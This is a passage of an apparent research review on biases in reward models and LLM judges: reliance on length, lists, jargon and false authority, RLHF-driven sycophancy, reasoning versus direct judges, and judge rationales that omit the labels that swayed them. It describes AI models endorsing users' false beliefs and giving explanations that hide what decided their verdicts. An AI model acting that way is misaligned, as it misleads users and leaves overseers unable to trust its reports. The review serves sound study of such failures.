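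The example simplifies in several ways. It uses numerical labels, whereas reward models learn from choices between pairs of responses, with the Bradley–Terry loss. This difference changes the size of the weights, but their ratio stays the same if the features are normally distributed. More importantly, the example assumes that the reading error is equally large for every response. A real network may read a chat reply well and a proof badly, and a flexible one could learn to rely on length mainly where it reads badly. A real network also has to learn to read content during training, while length is available from the start. Finally, there are many cues, which correlate with each other as well as with quality.

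Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a reward model's reliance on each feature by the same kind of least-squares weights. They stress that the weights depend on the set of responses used to compute them, so a reward model has no single level of reliance on length. They also note that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, which can make a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one. In the linear example, if the correlation between content and length were 1, the data could not determine their separate weights, however many pairs the raters marked.

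### Cues in preference data

Single cues usually predict real preference labels only weakly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzed human preferences and found that the chosen responses were slightly longer on average, but length alone could not separate them from the rejected ones. Sentiment and politeness also had limited influence. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in pairwise comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer even when they were no better on the qualities that matter for patient safety.

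Some cues predict annotators' choices better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind several leading open reward models. Annotators chose the response with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model scoring these pairs on one cue alone would minimise its loss by adding about 0.64 points to a response's score for a list, or 0.18 for jargon.

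Researchers have to think of a cue before they can count it, and Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this step in *UNMASK*. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any response. The program keeps the patterns that predict the label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. Ravuru and Srivastava developed the method for text classifiers and also ran it on each part of RewardBench 2.

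In the Focus part, where the wrong responses drift from the request, length and formatting predicted rejection. About 82% of responses longer than 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter ones, as implied by the reported odds ratio of 6.4. Having more than three bullet points was almost as predictive. In the Safety part, refusal wording predicted the chosen responses, and 89% of responses containing an apology were chosen. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" predicted the chosen response with an odds ratio of 22.7. In the part with precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns predicted whether a response was chosen.

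These patterns are in the benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses them. The length pattern in Focus is the opposite of the usual bias, so a reward model that favours long responses would score worse there. Refusal wording is a doubtful example of a shallow cue, because a safe response often should decline the request. The wording becomes a shortcut only if a model rewards "sorry" whether or not the request was harmful.

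The same caution applies to correlations between length and the scores of trained reward models. On RewardBench 2, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.369 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model from AllenAI and 0.267 for one from Skywork. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, analysed 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The reward model's preferred responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between score and length was 0.31. The longest response scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

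*PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions, which seems right. But the correlations cannot show how much length itself affects those decisions. In the linear example, the model that reads content perfectly gives length no weight, yet its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with length because better responses tend to be longer. For the model with noisy reading, the correlation is 0.66.

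### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured reliance more directly by isolating five cues (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness). For each cue, they used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses to 100 questions, with the cue exaggerated in one response and absent from the other. In a jargon example about exercise, a plain remark about blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

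Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these judgements with those of three LLM judges and four reward models. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the Skywork collection.

The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five cues, their preferences conflicted with people's in 39.4% of cases, compared with about half if they had chosen at random. Reward models tended to choose responses with an exaggerated cue (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to avoid them (−0.12).

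The 39.4% figure may overstate the disagreement. People could call a pair a tie, but the measure counts them as preferring the plainer version unless a majority chose the exaggerated one. A model that slightly preferred the exaggerated version of a tied pair would therefore count as disagreeing with them. The figure for each cue is also uncertain by several percentage points because it is based on 100 pairs.

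The average hides large differences between cues. On structure, reward models and people preferred the structured version about equally often and disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The models had learned a real human preference from the labels. It is harder to say whether that preference is a bias, since a list can make an answer easier to use.

Reward models preferred responses with exaggerated jargon or vagueness far more often than people did, and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The training labels favored jargon only slightly, and people liked it even less when it was the main difference between two responses. This fits the linear example, because experts who write good answers often use technical terms, and a model that cannot judge the expertise may reward the terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the disagreement also arises because human judges notice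 a cue more easily when it is isolated than when it is one of many differences.

Overall, the reward models chose the response that agreed with the user slightly less often than people did, but their choices still differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs. The LLM judges chose the agreeing response in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about half.

### From raters who like agreement to a reward for agreement

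Agreement with the user is the cue for which researchers have best explained how biased labels produce a biased reward. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when that belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how sycophancy arises under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy model on a reward learned from people's preferences.

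When a prompt conveys a false belief, the possible responses can be divided into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. The reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can create a gap. Comparing two agreeing responses shows which is better, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting.

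For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two rewards equals the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. If raters' choices fit the formula and there is enough data to learn them exactly, the reward gap equals this average. The reward then favours agreement on a prompt if and only if the average is positive.

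The measure averages log-odds, so one strong preference can outweigh several weak ones. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing responses with one correction. They prefer each of nine agreeing responses to the correction with probability 55%, which gives log-odds of about 0.2 each. They find the tenth so bad that they prefer the correction 95% of the time, which gives about −2.94. The average is about −0.11, so the learned reward favours correction on average, although raters leaned towards agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

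Real choices won't fit the formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias toward agreement still leads the reward model to reward it. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is about 0.22, so average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee a reward for agreement. Choosing agreement about 55.5% of the time on every pair would give average log-odds of 0.22.

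The theory doesn't explain why raters would prefer a false answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find the agreeing response kinder or more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share the user's misconception and mark the agreeing response as correct. Shared misconceptions should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, so they conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards than using independent raters. They did not test this.

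They measured how often existing reward models favour responses that agree with a user's error. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Training a policy model on such rewards can make it more sycophantic.

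### Biased labels or limited reading

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy comes from people's preferences and not from a failure of reward modelling. Their proof cannot establish this, because it assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any function. Those assumptions rule out limited reading as a cause, so any remaining bias must come from the labels. Their measurements do not establish it either. A reward model might favour a user's wrong answer because raters rewarded agreement, or because it cannot identify the right answer and relies on agreement instead.

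The linear example shows what would tell the explanations apart. Add a rater bias, so that Y = 2C + 0.57L + noise, and let the model read content perfectly. The weight on length is 0.57, the same as for the model that misreads content and learns from unbiased labels. Testing both models on pairs with equal content would show the same preference for length. They differ in how they respond to changes in training:

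| Change in training | Weight on length: raters like length, model reads perfectly | Weight on length: raters ignore length, model misreads content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| A model that reads content perfectly | 0.57 | 0 |
| Responses whose length is unrelated to their content | 0.57 | 0 |
| Labels that depend only on content | 0 | 0.57 |

When raters favor a shallow cue and the reward model also misreads responses, the two effects add together in the weight the model gives the cue. A model that reads responses more accurately should therefore rely less on the cue, until only the weight from the raters' own preference remains.

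Ravuru and Srivastava made a comparison of this kind with text classifiers instead of reward models. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same labels to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then edited the surface patterns out of the text while preserving the correct answer, and checked whether the predictions changed. Despite the identical labels, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, which has stronger initial training, relied on six.

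The result did not hold on a second task, detecting toxic comments. Both models relied on all ten patterns, which were mostly mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger initial training does not break the association between identity and toxicity in this data. Better language understanding evidently reduces reliance on some cues but not others, which is to be expected if some of that reliance comes from the labels.

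*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports a loosely similar result for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. These models relied on the length of the options when the visual differences were subtle. Limited reading would produce this pattern, but in reward models the same pattern could have another cause. Liu and colleagues found that a leading reward model did worst against misleading style in mathematics and code. The model may rely more on style in those domains, or it may have learned a constant preference for style from raters, which decides more pairs when the model detects little difference in content.

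*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with people and provides the most direct evidence on the question, which suggests that different cues have different causes. The labels are enough to explain the models' preference for structure, but not their preference for jargon and vagueness, which people did not share. Limited reading probably accounts for much of that difference. However, the people who judged the test pairs were not the annotators who had labelled the training data, and the two groups may have had different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement between models and people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding counterexamples to the training data, but both explanations predict a reduction, because such examples make the cue a worse predictor of the label.

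Their four reward models differed in size but were trained on the same dataset, which is nearly the right design for separating the causes. However, the main results average the four models. If the results were reported for each model, a preference for jargon that shrank as model size increased would suggest that limited reading was the cause, while one that stayed level would suggest that the labels were. The corresponding test for agreement is whether a reward model favours the user's mistake even on questions it can answer correctly.

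The two explanations also overlap because raters, too, can read content poorly. A rater may mark a false answer as better because they share its misconception, or because a long response looks thorough and they have no time to check it. Their error enters the training data as a preference, and a reward model would still learn it even if it processed the content of every response perfectly.

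## Does reasoning before the verdict reduce reliance on shallow cues?

Written reasoning gives a judge extra computation, which should help if the judge relies on length because it evaluates content poorly. But if the judge has learned to prefer length itself, reasoning may leave that preference intact even if accuracy rises.

The earlier hypothetical judge follows length in 40% of cases and assesses content in the rest. If reasoning raises its accuracy on content from 70% to 90%, its overall accuracy rises from 82% to 94% when the longer answer is better, and from 42% to 54% when the shorter answer is better. Both figures rise by 12 points, so the gap between them stays at 40 points, and only a narrower gap would show that the judge had become less sensitive to length.

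Counting how many verdicts change when researchers add a cue is a better measure of reliance, but it has a similar problem, because a cue overturns only close verdicts. Reasoning that makes a judge surer of the right answer will reduce the number of changed verdicts, even if a cue such as length adds as much to an answer's score as before. The remaining preference for length would matter little on a fixed test set, but a policy model could exploit it by choosing the longer of two correct answers.

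### Evidence that reasoning helps

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models both with and without thinking before they answered. They used the same prompts in both modes and showed every pair of responses in both orders. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 89.7% and took about 1.8 times the computation.

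Most of that gain came from two of the benchmark's four parts. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1% on Reasoning and from 60.1% to 78.8% on Chat Hard, which contains subtle comparisons. On Safety it rose by only 3.5 points, to 87.7%, while a detailed rubric without thinking reached 95.3%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety with or without thinking.

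Jayarao and colleagues added cues to a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items and checked how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict. When another model lengthened the wrong answer, the judge kept 73.9% of its verdicts without thinking and 83.5% with thinking. Thinking also raised average consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when the answers swapped places, and from 86.6% to 91.8% when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them. But when the prompt attributed an answer to a named system or a human expert, thinking lowered consistency on Chat Hard from 85.7% to 83.7%.

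Some verdicts would have changed without any cue, because both modes sampled their words at random. One test gives a rough estimate of how many by adding an irrelevant sentence, for instance that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. On Chat Hard, this sentence changed 15.9% of verdicts without thinking and 10.9% with it, while lengthening the wrong answer changed 40.6% and 28.1%. The excess due to length was therefore about 25 points without thinking and 17 with it. On Reasoning, lengthening the answer changed about as many verdicts as the irrelevant sentence did in both modes.

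Thinking seems to have reduced sensitivity to length on Chat Hard by about a third, and the rest of the improvement seems to come from steadier verdicts overall. This estimate is rough because the length test used only items with verifiable answers. The paper also calls these figures consistency in its text but accuracy in a caption.

### Evidence that biases remain

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output, both of which reason before answering. They compared these with GPT-4o and with a non-reasoning relative of each, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. All five models are old by 2026 standards. The judges compared pairs of responses from four preference datasets and answered ten-option questions in mathematics, chemistry, history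 and psychology.

When Wang and colleagues' prompt falsely claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer, R1's accuracy on one preference dataset fell from 73% to 37%. Averaged over the four preference datasets, R1 lost 20.5 points and V3, which did not reason, lost 32.5. The reasoning version of Llama lost 27.8 points and the ordinary version 36.5. These results are more favourable to reasoning than the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are no more robust than other models on preference data. But GPT-4o, which did not reason, lost only 7.3 points, so the choice of model family mattered more than reasoning did.

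Answer order also affected R1, though less than it affected V3. R1 favoured the second answer, and on one dataset it was right 85% of the time when the correct answer came second and 60% when it came first. Across the four preference datasets, this gap averaged 11 points for R1 and almost 35 for V3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, which pushed the DeepSeek models further towards the second. They call this superficial reflection bias. Reasoning did not remove the bias from R1, and V3 showed a similar pattern without writing any reasoning, so a judge can have the bias either way. The researchers suggest that the DeepSeek models acquired it from similar training data.

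The clearest evidence about when reasoning helps comes from questions in which a supposed authority endorsed a wrong option. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 (direct) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% |

The false authority reduced R1's accuracy much less than V3's in mathematics and chemistry, but reduced both by almost the same amount in history and psychology. This is probably because a model can often work out the answer to a mathematics or chemistry question but mostly has to remember the answer to a history question, so reasoning provides much less of an independent check on the authority in history. Small differences in these results mean little, since R1's chemistry accuracy without any added cue ranged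 from 76% to 95% across the experiments.

The mathematics questions also show that one model can lose more accuracy than another while changing fewer of its answers. With false claims about majority opinion, R1's accuracy fell from 92% to 82% and V3's from 56% to 54%, but R1 kept its original answer on 82% of questions and V3 on 76%. V3 lost less accuracy because many of the answers it changed were already wrong.

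A judge that reasons before its verdict also does not automatically examine the cue. On one preference dataset with false majority claims, a system prompt that warned about specific biases raised V3's accuracy from 43% to 72% and R1's from 50% to 68%. A general instruction to reflect on possible bias left V3 at 43% and raised R1 only to 57%. V3, which judges directly, did better with the specific warning than R1, which reasons first, did without it.

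*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three 32-billion-parameter models on predicting income, reoffending and credit default rather than on grading. Thinking resolved 620 cases in which changing only a person's sex or race changed the decision, but it created 3,508 new ones.

### Single-pass decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe introduced Jev, which it calls a "System One" model. Jev takes a text, a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer in a single pass through the network, without generating any text. Jev and similar decision models from several other companies are all direct judges.

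Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models with generative judges on eleven benchmarks. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave its verdicts without reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned first, and GPT-5.6 ran in both modes. All the judges received the same criteria, including an instruction not to reward an answer for length, formatting or a confident tone alone. The results may therefore understate how sensitive judges would be to these cues without that instruction.

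The direct judges differed widely. On JudgeBench's hard problems, the decision models scored from 66.6% to 84.6%. Five of the 14 were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five benchmarks that asked judges to choose between two or four responses. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 improved on most tests, as did the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B:

| Test | GPT-5.6, direct | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Qwen3.5-4B, direct | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning |
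|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar | 87.8% | 89.6% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (sample) | 82.7% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| Best of 16 answers | 74.4% | 91.2% | not run | not run |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.431 | 0.432 | not run | not run |

GPT-5.6 gained most when it had to find a correct answer among 16 attempts at a problem with a checkable solution. Its agreement with people's ratings of helpfulness did not improve. An earlier study by Li and colleagues, which Subramanian cites, found a similar division. Jev was competitive with frontier judges on ordinary preferences but 9 to 20 points behind them at verifying correctness.

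The Qwen3.5-4B results help separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size. Kev-4B, a decision model built from the same base model, scored 66.6% on JudgeBench, about the same as Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B to the level of GPT-5.6 without reasoning, so Subramanian attributes Kev-4B's shortfall mainly to its lack of reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

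Subramanian tested the reasoning version in only one answer order but averaged the direct version over both. Averaging raised Kev-4B's accuracy by 5.5 points, so this difference probably did not inflate the gain from reasoning. The reasoning version also had a limit of 4,000 tokens, and on 63% of JudgeBench pairs the program had to cut off the reasoning and force a verdict. These forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the others, so partial reasoning evidently gave the judge most of the benefit.

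### Which cues reasoning affected

On JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 9.7% of pairs without reasoning and 1.4% with it. One of the two verdicts must be wrong when they differ, so these changes accounted for roughly 5 points of GPT-5.6's error rate without reasoning and less than 1 point with it. That drop makes up about half of its 8.7-point gain in accuracy. The other half came from pairs that it had judged wrongly in both orders.

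Even the reduction in verdicts that change when the answers are reordered may not reflect a weaker preference for a position. A judge that cannot tell which answer is right may rely on their order or guess, and its verdicts become stable once it can solve the problem.

RM-Bench could have directly tested whether reasoning reduces reliance on length and formatting, but Subramanian ran only judges without reasoning on it. GPT-5.6 was 11.3 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the correct answer was. The gap was 19.2 points for Haiku and 12.9 to 33.1 points for the decision models. On EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 hand-written pairs covering six biases, GPT-5.6 scored 96.2% without reasoning, which left almost no room for improvement. With reasoning it scored 97.5%, a difference of one pair.

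Reasoning did not clearly protect judges against false citations. In Subramanian's test on answers from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, adding a false citation to the worse answer changed roughly 30% of verdicts for every generative judge, including Opus with reasoning. It changed fewer verdicts, 17 to 28%, for the decision models.

Tone had a larger effect. When CALM's rewrites made the better answer sound angry, fearful or sad, the generative judges kept only 9 to 42% of their verdicts, and Opus with reasoning still changed more than half of its verdicts on the sad versions. GPT-5.6 and Opus independently checked the rewrites and passed at least 83% as having the same substance. A user might reasonably prefer an answer that isn't angry, so not all of these changes are errors. But they suggest a limit to what reasoning can do, since working out which answer is correct doesn't determine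 how much its tone should count.

### Working out the answer or comparing responses

Subramanian also gave the decision models a reference answer, a short final answer that GPT-5.6 produced by solving each problem once with reasoning. A decision model then read each response separately and estimated the probability that the response's final answer agreed with the reference. On JudgeBench, this raised Kev-4B's score from 66.6% to 88.0%, and 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. These 11 were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 with reasoning (93.1%) and Opus with reasoning (94.7%).

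This suggests that the step missing from direct judges is working out the answer, not comparing the responses with it. Decision models that had differed by more than 14 points performed almost equally well once they had the answer. This explanation fits Tan and colleagues' earlier finding that models judged JudgeBench pairs about as well as they solved the underlying questions.

The improvement came mainly from having the answer, although the decision models' task was also simpler because they judged one response at a time and answered a narrower question. In another of Subramanian's methods, which shared both features, Haiku wrote a checklist for each problem without solving it, and the decision models used the checklist to assess each response separately. This left Kev-4B at 68.3% on JudgeBench and lowered Jev from 82.3% to 79.1%.

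The method still relies on reasoning, because GPT-5.6 has to reason to write the reference that Jev uses to judge responses. A mistake in the reference can lead Jev to a wrong verdict. The method saves money when many responses share a problem, because Jev can judge them all with the same reference. Choosing among 16 answers cost $0.0051 per problem with one reference and 16 calls to Jev, compared with $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning. Jev chose a correct answer 90.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6 91.2%.

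A reference answer also removed the effect of elaborate style. Kev-4B's gap on RM-Bench went from 26.0 points to 1.9 points in the opposite direction, and Jev's fell from 12.9 points to 0.1. In the linear example of a reward model, perfect reading of content had a similar effect when raters had no preference for length. But a reference also changes the task. The judge only has to check whether two final answers match, so a learned preference for long responses need not affect its verdict. The result therefore cannot show whether the original bias came from limited reading or from biased labels.

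Reference answers are much less useful when a task has no single correct answer. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A reference answer is little help in checking whether a response followed an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. On the Focus part, Kev-4B scored 70% with a reference and 93% when it compared the responses directly.

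Jayarao and colleagues found a smaller benefit from references. Without thinking, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning part rose from 77.1% to 85.7% when it was given a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With thinking and no reference, the model reached 96.1%. The judge still had to decide which response was better overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a much weaker model than GPT-5.6, so its answers may have been wrong more often.

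### When the judge already has the answer

If judges need reasoning mainly to work out the answer, it should help them less when the prompt already contains that answer. In *SLMJury*, small judges always saw the correct answer beside the response they were grading. Thirteen of them gave verdicts under both a 10-token limit and an 8,192-token limit, with 64,824 verdicts in each setting.

On mathematics, quick verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 judges, by 2 to 7 points on the datasets where they helped. The strongest judges also did slightly better with quick verdicts over all eight benchmarks. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) scored 89.6% with 10 tokens and 87.2% with 8,192. The weakest judge improved with reasoning, from 43.2% to 65.5%. This pattern fits the explanation that comparing a response with a known answer takes little reasoning, at least for a reasonably capable model.

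On general tasks, however, reasoning was better for eight of the 13 judges. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. *SLMJury* attributes this gain to common-sense inference, which is hard to complete in ten tokens. But the prompt included the correct answer for these questions as well, so the judge did not have to solve them. Perhaps it had trouble identifying which option the response had chosen. The two settings also used different prompts, which could explain part of the difference, whether reasoning helped or hurt.

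The same experiments measured how much accuracy depended on which of six attitudes, such as strictness or leniency, the system prompt told the judge to adopt. Reasoning widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst of these prompts for three of the five judges and narrowed it for two. For Phi-4-mini, the gap grew from 1.1 points with quick verdicts to 11.7 with reasoning, while for LLaMA-3.1-8B it shrank from 10.5 to 6.2. The results show that a longer rationale can make the verdict more sensitive to an outside influence, although these instructions are not features of the response being judged.

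On open-ended tasks, reasoning made small judges agree more with larger models but not with people. Phi-4-Reasoning's scores on MT-Bench conversations correlated at 0.57 with those of two large models, compared with 0.22 for ordinary Phi-4. On news summaries that people had rated, ordinary Phi-4's scores correlated at 0.52 with the human ratings, compared with 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning.

### Sending uncertain cases to a reasoning judge

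Since reasoning is expensive and often unnecessary, a direct judge could handle the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a reasoning judge. F/S-RM combines both judges in one reward model with a fast and a slow mode. Subramanian tested the approach with separate models. A decision model judged every pair, and if its confidence fell below a threshold, Opus judged the pair again with reasoning. Subramanian set the threshold on a small part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest.

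Escalating only some pairs to Opus worked well on LLMBar. Perplexity's pplx-decider escalated 17% of pairs, and the combined system reached 91.7%, the same as Opus alone, for 21% of the cost. JudgeBench required many more escalations. The combined system reached 91.5% with pplx-decider, which escalated 41% of pairs, and 92.3% with Jev, which escalated 60%, while Opus alone scored 94.4%. Kev-4B was a poor first judge because it had to escalate 80% of pairs on LLMBar for the combined system to come within a point of Opus.

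The difference depends on whether a judge is less confident when it is wrong. Given a random correct verdict and a random incorrect one, Jev was more confident in the correct one 71 to 88% of the time, depending on the benchmark. For Kev-4B, the range was 63 to 81%. A threshold may also fail on new data. On RewardBench 2, Jev passed on no cases with the threshold set for it.

Escalation cannot catch an error that the direct judge makes confidently, and it doesn't help when the reasoning judge makes the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that this happens often. The study compared Jev and an earlier version of pplx-decider with small, fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reasoned first. It checked the judges' 5,003 verdicts, each on one criterion for one submission, against human labels.

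The decision models, Jev and pplx-decider, were about as accurate as the reasoning judges. In 27 comparisons with the reasoning judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four, and pplx-decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. To see whether the two kinds of judge made different mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded criteria. On these cases, the reasoning judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, and the same wrong answer as pplx-decider in 86.5%.

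Some overlap would occur by chance, especially if all the judges tend to grade low. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been 50.3% for Jev and 47.9% for pplx-decider, based on how often each reasoning judge gave the same wrong grade to other submissions with the same criterion and human label. With higher reasoning effort, the reasoning judges repeated Jev's confident errors 97.2% of the time. Escalation therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge when the fallback was one of these fast models, even with a threshold chosen using the test labels.

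These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because no reasoning judge was also tested without it. The shared errors may also have causes other than shallow cues. On datasets with several raters, the raters had disagreed among themselves in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges also graded more harshly than people on most of the datasets. On learners' essays, 36.3% of people's grades were at the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the reasoning judges. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, further reasoning about the criteria would not reveal those conventions.

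In one dataset of answers to Reddit questions, some written by Reddit users and some by ChatGPT, the human labels followed a shallow cue. A simple rule based only on which of the two wrote each answer matched 68.1% of the labels. No judge, with or without reasoning, differed significantly from that rule in accuracy. A judge could therefore do about as well as any of those tested on this dataset just by recognising ChatGPT's style.

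## Does a judge's written reasoning show what decided its verdict?

A judge's written reasoning is reliable evidence of what decided its verdict only if the judge mentions the things that change its verdicts. For example, a judge may write that the short answer about 91 won because 7 × 13 = 91, even if the answer's length decided the verdict. Researchers can test this by changing a cue, such as length, and checking whether the judge's reasons mention that cue when the verdict changes.

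### Labels that change verdicts without appearing in the reasons

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses two measures to test whether a judge's written reasoning shows what decided its verdict. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels on two responses swap places. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that give the label as a reason for the verdict.

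The experiment used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the researchers added invented labels, for instance that one response dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, or that a human expert had written one and an unknown source the other. The responses stayed the same. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the better response and gave a short reason, with random sampling turned off.

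GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950. When the labels were swapped, it picked the first answer in 42%, a shift of 30 points towards answers labelled as new. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. An expert label moved GPT-4o by 18 points on ELI5 when the other answer came from an unknown source, and a plain "human" label moved it by 7. Neither judge mentioned a label in any rationale, and both wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness.

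The paper defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that changed, but calculates it as the difference between two selection rates, which gives only the net change. With 100 pairs, selection rates of 72% and 42% could result from anywhere between 30 and 86 changed verdicts. Probably nearly all the changes were towards the answer labelled newer. If so, GPT-4o would have chosen the first answer in about 42 pairs and the second in about 28 regardless of the labels, and followed the date in the other 30 or so. A judge that mentioned the date in exactly the pairs where it changed the verdict would then have an acknowledgment rate of about 30%, so the measured rate of zero should be compared with that.

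The prompt made the judges less likely to mention the date. It asked for the verdict first and the reason second, so both models acted as direct judges, adding a justification that could not have influenced the verdict. It also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A date is a poor answer to that request, even for a judge that could somehow tell that the date had mattered.

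Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, kept this prompt and the two datasets but tested six judges, all of them old by current standards. They also added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Over all labels and judges, the average shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the average acknowledgment rate was 10% and 2%. A few of the individual results show how loosely the two measures are connected:

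| Judge | Label | Dataset | Net shift in verdicts | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | ELI5 | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | LitBench | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | ELI5 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | LitBench | 29 points | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | LitBench | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | −3 points | 46% |

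Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its ELI5 rationales, although swapping the ethnicity labels had almost no net effect on its verdicts. Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in a quarter of its rationales, and swapping the labels had no net effect. Some verdict changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. This second paper also counts any explicit reference to a label as an acknowledgment, so its count might include rationales that mentioned ethnicity only to dismiss it.

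The date label moved Qwen3-235B's verdicts about equally on factual answers (ELI5) and stories (LitBench), yet the model mentioned the date eleven times as often on the factual answers. The acknowledgment rate thus seems to depend heavily on what the judge treats as appropriate to mention for that kind of text. Someone auditing Qwen3-235B by its rationales would have found a date bias on ELI5, missed it on LitBench, and suspected an ethnicity bias for which the verdicts give little evidence.

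### Leaving out a cue and giving false reasons

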